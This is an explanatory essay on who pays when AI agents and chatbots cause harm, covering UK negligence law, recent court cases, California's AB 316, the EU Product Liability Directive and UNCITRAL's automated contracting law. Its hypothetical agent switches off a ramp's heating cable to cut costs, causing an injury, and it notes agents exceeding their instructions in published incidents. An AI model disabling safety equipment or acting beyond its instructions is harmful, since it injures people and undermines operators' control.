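Suppose a shopping centre puts an AI agent in charge of its heating and lighting and tells it to cut the electricity bill. One freezing night the agent switches off the heating cable under the entrance ramp. In the morning a visitor slips on the ice and breaks a wrist.

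### Why an agent is not like an employee

If a caretaker had carelessly switched off the cable, the shopping centre would have to pay, even if it had trained and supervised the caretaker well. This is vicarious liability, under which an employer answers for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work.

No one can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the taskforce's reasoning that vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable for the harm, and an AI system isn't one. By replacing the caretaker with software, the shopping centre has removed the visitor's easiest claim.

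The centre can still be vicariously liable for employees who misuse AI. If a caretaker approved the agent's plan for the night without reading it, the visitor could claim from the centre for the caretaker's carelessness. An inattentive approver is a poor safeguard, but in this respect the visitor is better off than if the agent had needed no approval.

### Contract, negligence and duties that cannot be delegated

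Companies that supply and use AI will mostly decide by contract who pays for what. The software supplier might promise the shopping centre that the agent will never turn off safety equipment, but limit the compensation it would owe for breaking that promise to £50,000. The promise could help the centre recover what it pays the visitor, but the visitor is not a party to the contract and normally can't rely on it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* warns that a company that adapts someone else's model may end up in a "squeezed middle", liable to its customers for failures that the model's developer has refused to cover.

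Without a contract, the usual claim is negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in that position would have, and so caused foreseeable harm. The taskforce's example is a radiologist, who owes a patient the same duty whether or not AI helps to read the scan. A radiologist who accepted the software's finding of "no tumour" without looking at the image would be an obvious defendant.

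The company that made the scan-reading tool might also owe the patient a duty if it knew or should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to be liable, because customers can use the model in so many ways that the developer may not foresee a particular use.

The taskforce also thought that a developer might be more likely to take on a duty of care if it had already issued updates to reduce risks. This seems to give developers an incentive not to issue updates. A&O Shearman thinks other risks probably outweigh that incentive, since an unfixed fault makes harm more likely and could itself be a breach of duty.

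An organisation keeps some duties even when someone else does the work. An NHS Trust, which runs public hospitals, owes its patients such a duty. If a supplier's faulty diagnostic tool harms a patient, the Trust could have to pay even if it took every reasonable step to keep patients safe. It could then claim a contribution from the supplier.

Employers have a similar duty to provide a safe system of work. So if one of the shopping centre's cleaners had slipped on the ramp, they might have a claim even if the visitor had none.

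### Liability for not using AI

The taskforce warned that professionals can also be liable for failing to use AI if a competent member of their profession would have used it. Its example is a radiologist who doesn't use a system that could have detected a patient's cancer.

A&O Shearman reports some surprise at this, because professionals normally choose their own tools. The warning is easiest to accept when the tool would have made a major difference, as in the cancer example. Some of the taskforce's other examples involve smaller differences.

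A radiologist could face a claim for ignoring an AI tool or for trusting it too much. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A court hearing either claim would ask what competent radiologists would have done, and the answer will change as they adopt better tools.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends that clinicians record why they used a tool, what they asked it, how they applied its output to the patient and why they agreed with it. A doctor who used AI to help reach a diagnosis could write that note from memory, but one who only approved an agent's finished recommendation might have little to write about how they applied the output or why they agreed with it.

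### When the supervisor was careful

A court can treat a careless user of an AI tool like other careless defendants, because it can examine a judgement the user made. When an AI agent has done the work, the court has to ask whether the people who supplied and supervised the agent took enough care.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that much depends on how autonomous the system was and how closely someone supervised it or should have done. The taskforce thought a professional who did not oversee an AI's output would probably be negligent. It also thought a developer or deployer was highly likely to be liable for what an AI did autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

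But suppose the shopping centre was careful. It tested the agent for a month, told it to leave all safety equipment on, and had staff read its log every morning. The agent misread an abbreviation on the wiring plan and mistook the ramp's heating cable for decorative lighting. The visitor might be unable to prove that a reasonable business would have done more, and the software supplier may have been careful too. If nobody was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", in the taskforce's words quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), and the visitor probably gets nothing.

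*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that defendants can't use an agent's unpredictability as a defense. Agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so anyone who deploys one should know that it might. The legal test for foreseeability also concerns the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about.

This is convincing about foreseeability. A business that lets software control its heating in January can foresee ice, even if it can't foresee a misread abbreviation. But the visitor still has to identify a reasonable precaution that the shopping centre failed to take, such as connecting the ramp to a thermostat that the agent couldn't override. Courts may expect more precautions as more incidents become public, which would leave fewer victims without a claim. But if courts required every possible precaution, the claim would no longer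 be one for negligence.

The visitor may also struggle to prove what caused the fall. A court normally asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's carelessness, and that may be impossible to answer if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce suggested that judges could draw inferences against a defendant who had failed to keep records, and that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. If several parties' breaches combined to cause the harm, showing that each contributed materially may be enough. CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026) reports that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants it to be easier to prove what caused AI harm and who should pay.

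### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, to buy a full-fare ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, but Air Canada's policy required passengers to apply before flying. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02.

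An English court would probably reach the same result. The taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as having authority to speak for it. A clear warning that the text is AI-generated and unreviewed would make this less likely.

A developer can defend itself more easily than a company that uses a chatbot to serve its customers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not believe it. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had worked to reduce such errors and had warned users about them. The judge reasoned that holding OpenAI liable just for offering a system that can make mistakes would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault.

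In the same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to go ahead. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. The judge accepted that the app could count as a product for claims about defects in its design, so Garcia would not have to rely only on negligence. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app was defective.

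*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that screens job applicants. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let Derek Mobley argue that Workday, the supplier, had acted as the employers' legal agent and so could be liable for discrimination. In May 2025 the judge allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, without deciding whether the software had discriminated.

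None of these cases involved an AI agent that planned and carried out a task by itself. A case that California filed on 16 November 2026 comes closer. Blycha and colleagues report that, following alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, the state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court has yet to rule.

### Three laws that say who answers

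Legislators have started to deal with the problem before many cases have reached the courts. California has barred one defence, the EU has extended strict liability to software, and the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, has written a model law for contracts that automated systems make.

| | Who pays | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 316 | Any developer, modifier or user of the AI who is liable under ordinary law | Everything an ordinary claim requires, which usually includes carelessness |
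| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, however careful it was, and in some cases an importer or other supplier | A defect, the damage and the link between them |
| UN model law on automated contracting | The user of the system, who has to honour the contract | That the user's system carried out the action |

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. A shopping centre in California therefore couldn't defend itself by blaming the AI agent, but it could still win by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

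The California Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that it knew of no defendant who had won with the defence AB 316 would bar. The bill mainly saves claimants from arguing against that defence. Business groups feared the bill would also stop defendants from presenting relevant evidence about an AI system, and the final text expressly protects evidence on the points they raised.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), helps someone with a physical injury much more. It counts software as a product, and the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. An agent that mistakes a ramp's heating for decoration might well count as defective.

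The directive also makes the defect easier to prove. If the claimant has a plausible case and the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, the court must presume the product was defective. It must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

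A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing to a third party's mistake. If the shopping centre's caretaker should have noticed the cable in the agent's log, the software supplier would still owe the visitor the full amount. The supplier also can't limit its liability to the victim by contract, as Doctronic tried to do in its terms for patients.

The shopping centre would not normally be liable under the directive, because it only used the agent. It could count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the agent outside the supplier's control and then put it into service. A company that sells another firm's agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer. The developer of the underlying model can be liable for a defective component.

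However, the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data that people don't use exclusively for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are the most likely result of mistakes in office work, such as a missed filing deadline or a savings transfer that causes a mortgage payment to fail. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), which also notes this gap, reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

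A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A supplier might try this defence when an agent does something bizarre. The defence would be harder to use once similar failures had become public, because the relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example because it can still update it.

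The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and EU countries have until 9 December to put them into national law. Austria will probably be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet submitted its bill to parliament.

The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The AI Act's duties may prevent some accidents, but a duty to monitor a system doesn't by itself compensate someone the system has injured.

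British product liability law is narrower than the EU's. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI that is part of a physical product, such as a robot, but not software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing this. For now, a person injured by defective standalone software could have no product liability claim in Britain, even though they would have one under the EU's new rules.

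The third law, UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), concerns unwanted contracts and is a template that countries can choose to enact. Suppose the shopping centre's agent orders 400 tonnes of road salt when the centre needs four. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the order counts as the centre's own, and the centre can't disown it merely because the result was unexpected.

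In a note, Reed and colleagues mention an exception for cases where the other party knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way. For example, a dealer who had sold the centre four tonnes every winter ought to ask whether an order for 400 tonnes was intended before sending it.

The model law does not help the visitor with the broken wrist. But it treats an agent's action as the user's own even if the user was not careless, which English negligence law does not do.

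### One answerable party or a whole supply chain

Reed and colleagues draw on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that coherent accountability requires the responsible party to have both knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. With AI agents, both are spread along the supply chain. Suppliers keep information about risks confidential or don't realise they have created any. Some risks appear only when several companies' products work together. The model's developer, the company that adapted it and the shopping centre might each have made a reasonable decision, but together those decisions could still leave ice on the ramp.

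They are concerned with regulation rather than compensation. They would keep the user primarily responsible but also involve the suppliers. Regulators could require firms to obtain information and cooperation from suppliers by contract, as the FCA already does when financial firms outsource their IT. Regulators could also supervise the largest suppliers directly, as British financial regulators can once the Treasury has designated a supplier as critical to the financial system.

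For decisions that have no agreed measure of quality, Reed and colleagues suggest requiring an AI system to perform at least as well as a person would in the same situation. Experts could then judge the agent's work as they judge a colleague's. They also want firms and regulators to monitor agents while they run, almost certainly with the help of other AI systems.

Microsoft, a major supplier of AI, funded the research, though the proposals would give suppliers more duties. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the proposals have practical problems. Foreign governments may object when British regulators supervise their companies, and a supplier that sells worldwide could face dozens of conflicting rules. Firms may also be reluctant to monitor their agents closely if the records could be used against the firms as evidence.

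From the victim's point of view, there is a strong case for making one party pay in full. The visitor knows the name of the shopping centre but probably not the software supplier or the model's developer. If each company owed only its own share, the visitor might have to sue all three, one of them abroad, and prove what each had done wrong. A party that expects to pay in full also has a reason to buy insurance and to demand the information that Reed and colleagues want suppliers to share.

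That party could be the business that uses the agent. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that American courts could plausibly extend employers' vicarious liability to AI agents that act for their users or designers. In the shopping centre's case, this could restore the claim the visitor would have had against the employer of a careless caretaker. It seems fair that replacing staff with software should not reduce what a business owes the people it injures. But employers aren't liable for every accident their employees cause, so a court would need a standard for deciding whether the agent had done something wrong. Courts could also use the human standard that Reed and colleagues propose for regulators.

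Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage businesses from using agents if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A small business might also have to pay for a fault in a product it could not inspect. This is a reason to make the manufacturer pay instead, as the EU has done for defective products, since the manufacturer can correct a fault for all its customers at once.

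The argument about knowledge and control is strongest against fines and other penalties, which imply that someone did wrong. It is weaker against compensation, because the party that pays the victim can be insured and may be able to recover the money from whoever caused the problem. Under the EU directive, for example, when several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and national law determines how they share the cost.

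Sharing the cost afterwards still depends on information the companies may not have exchanged. A shopping centre that had compensated the visitor would need the agent's logs and the supplier's test results to show the software was at fault. It would be in a much better position if its contract, agreed before the accident, gave it the right to see them.
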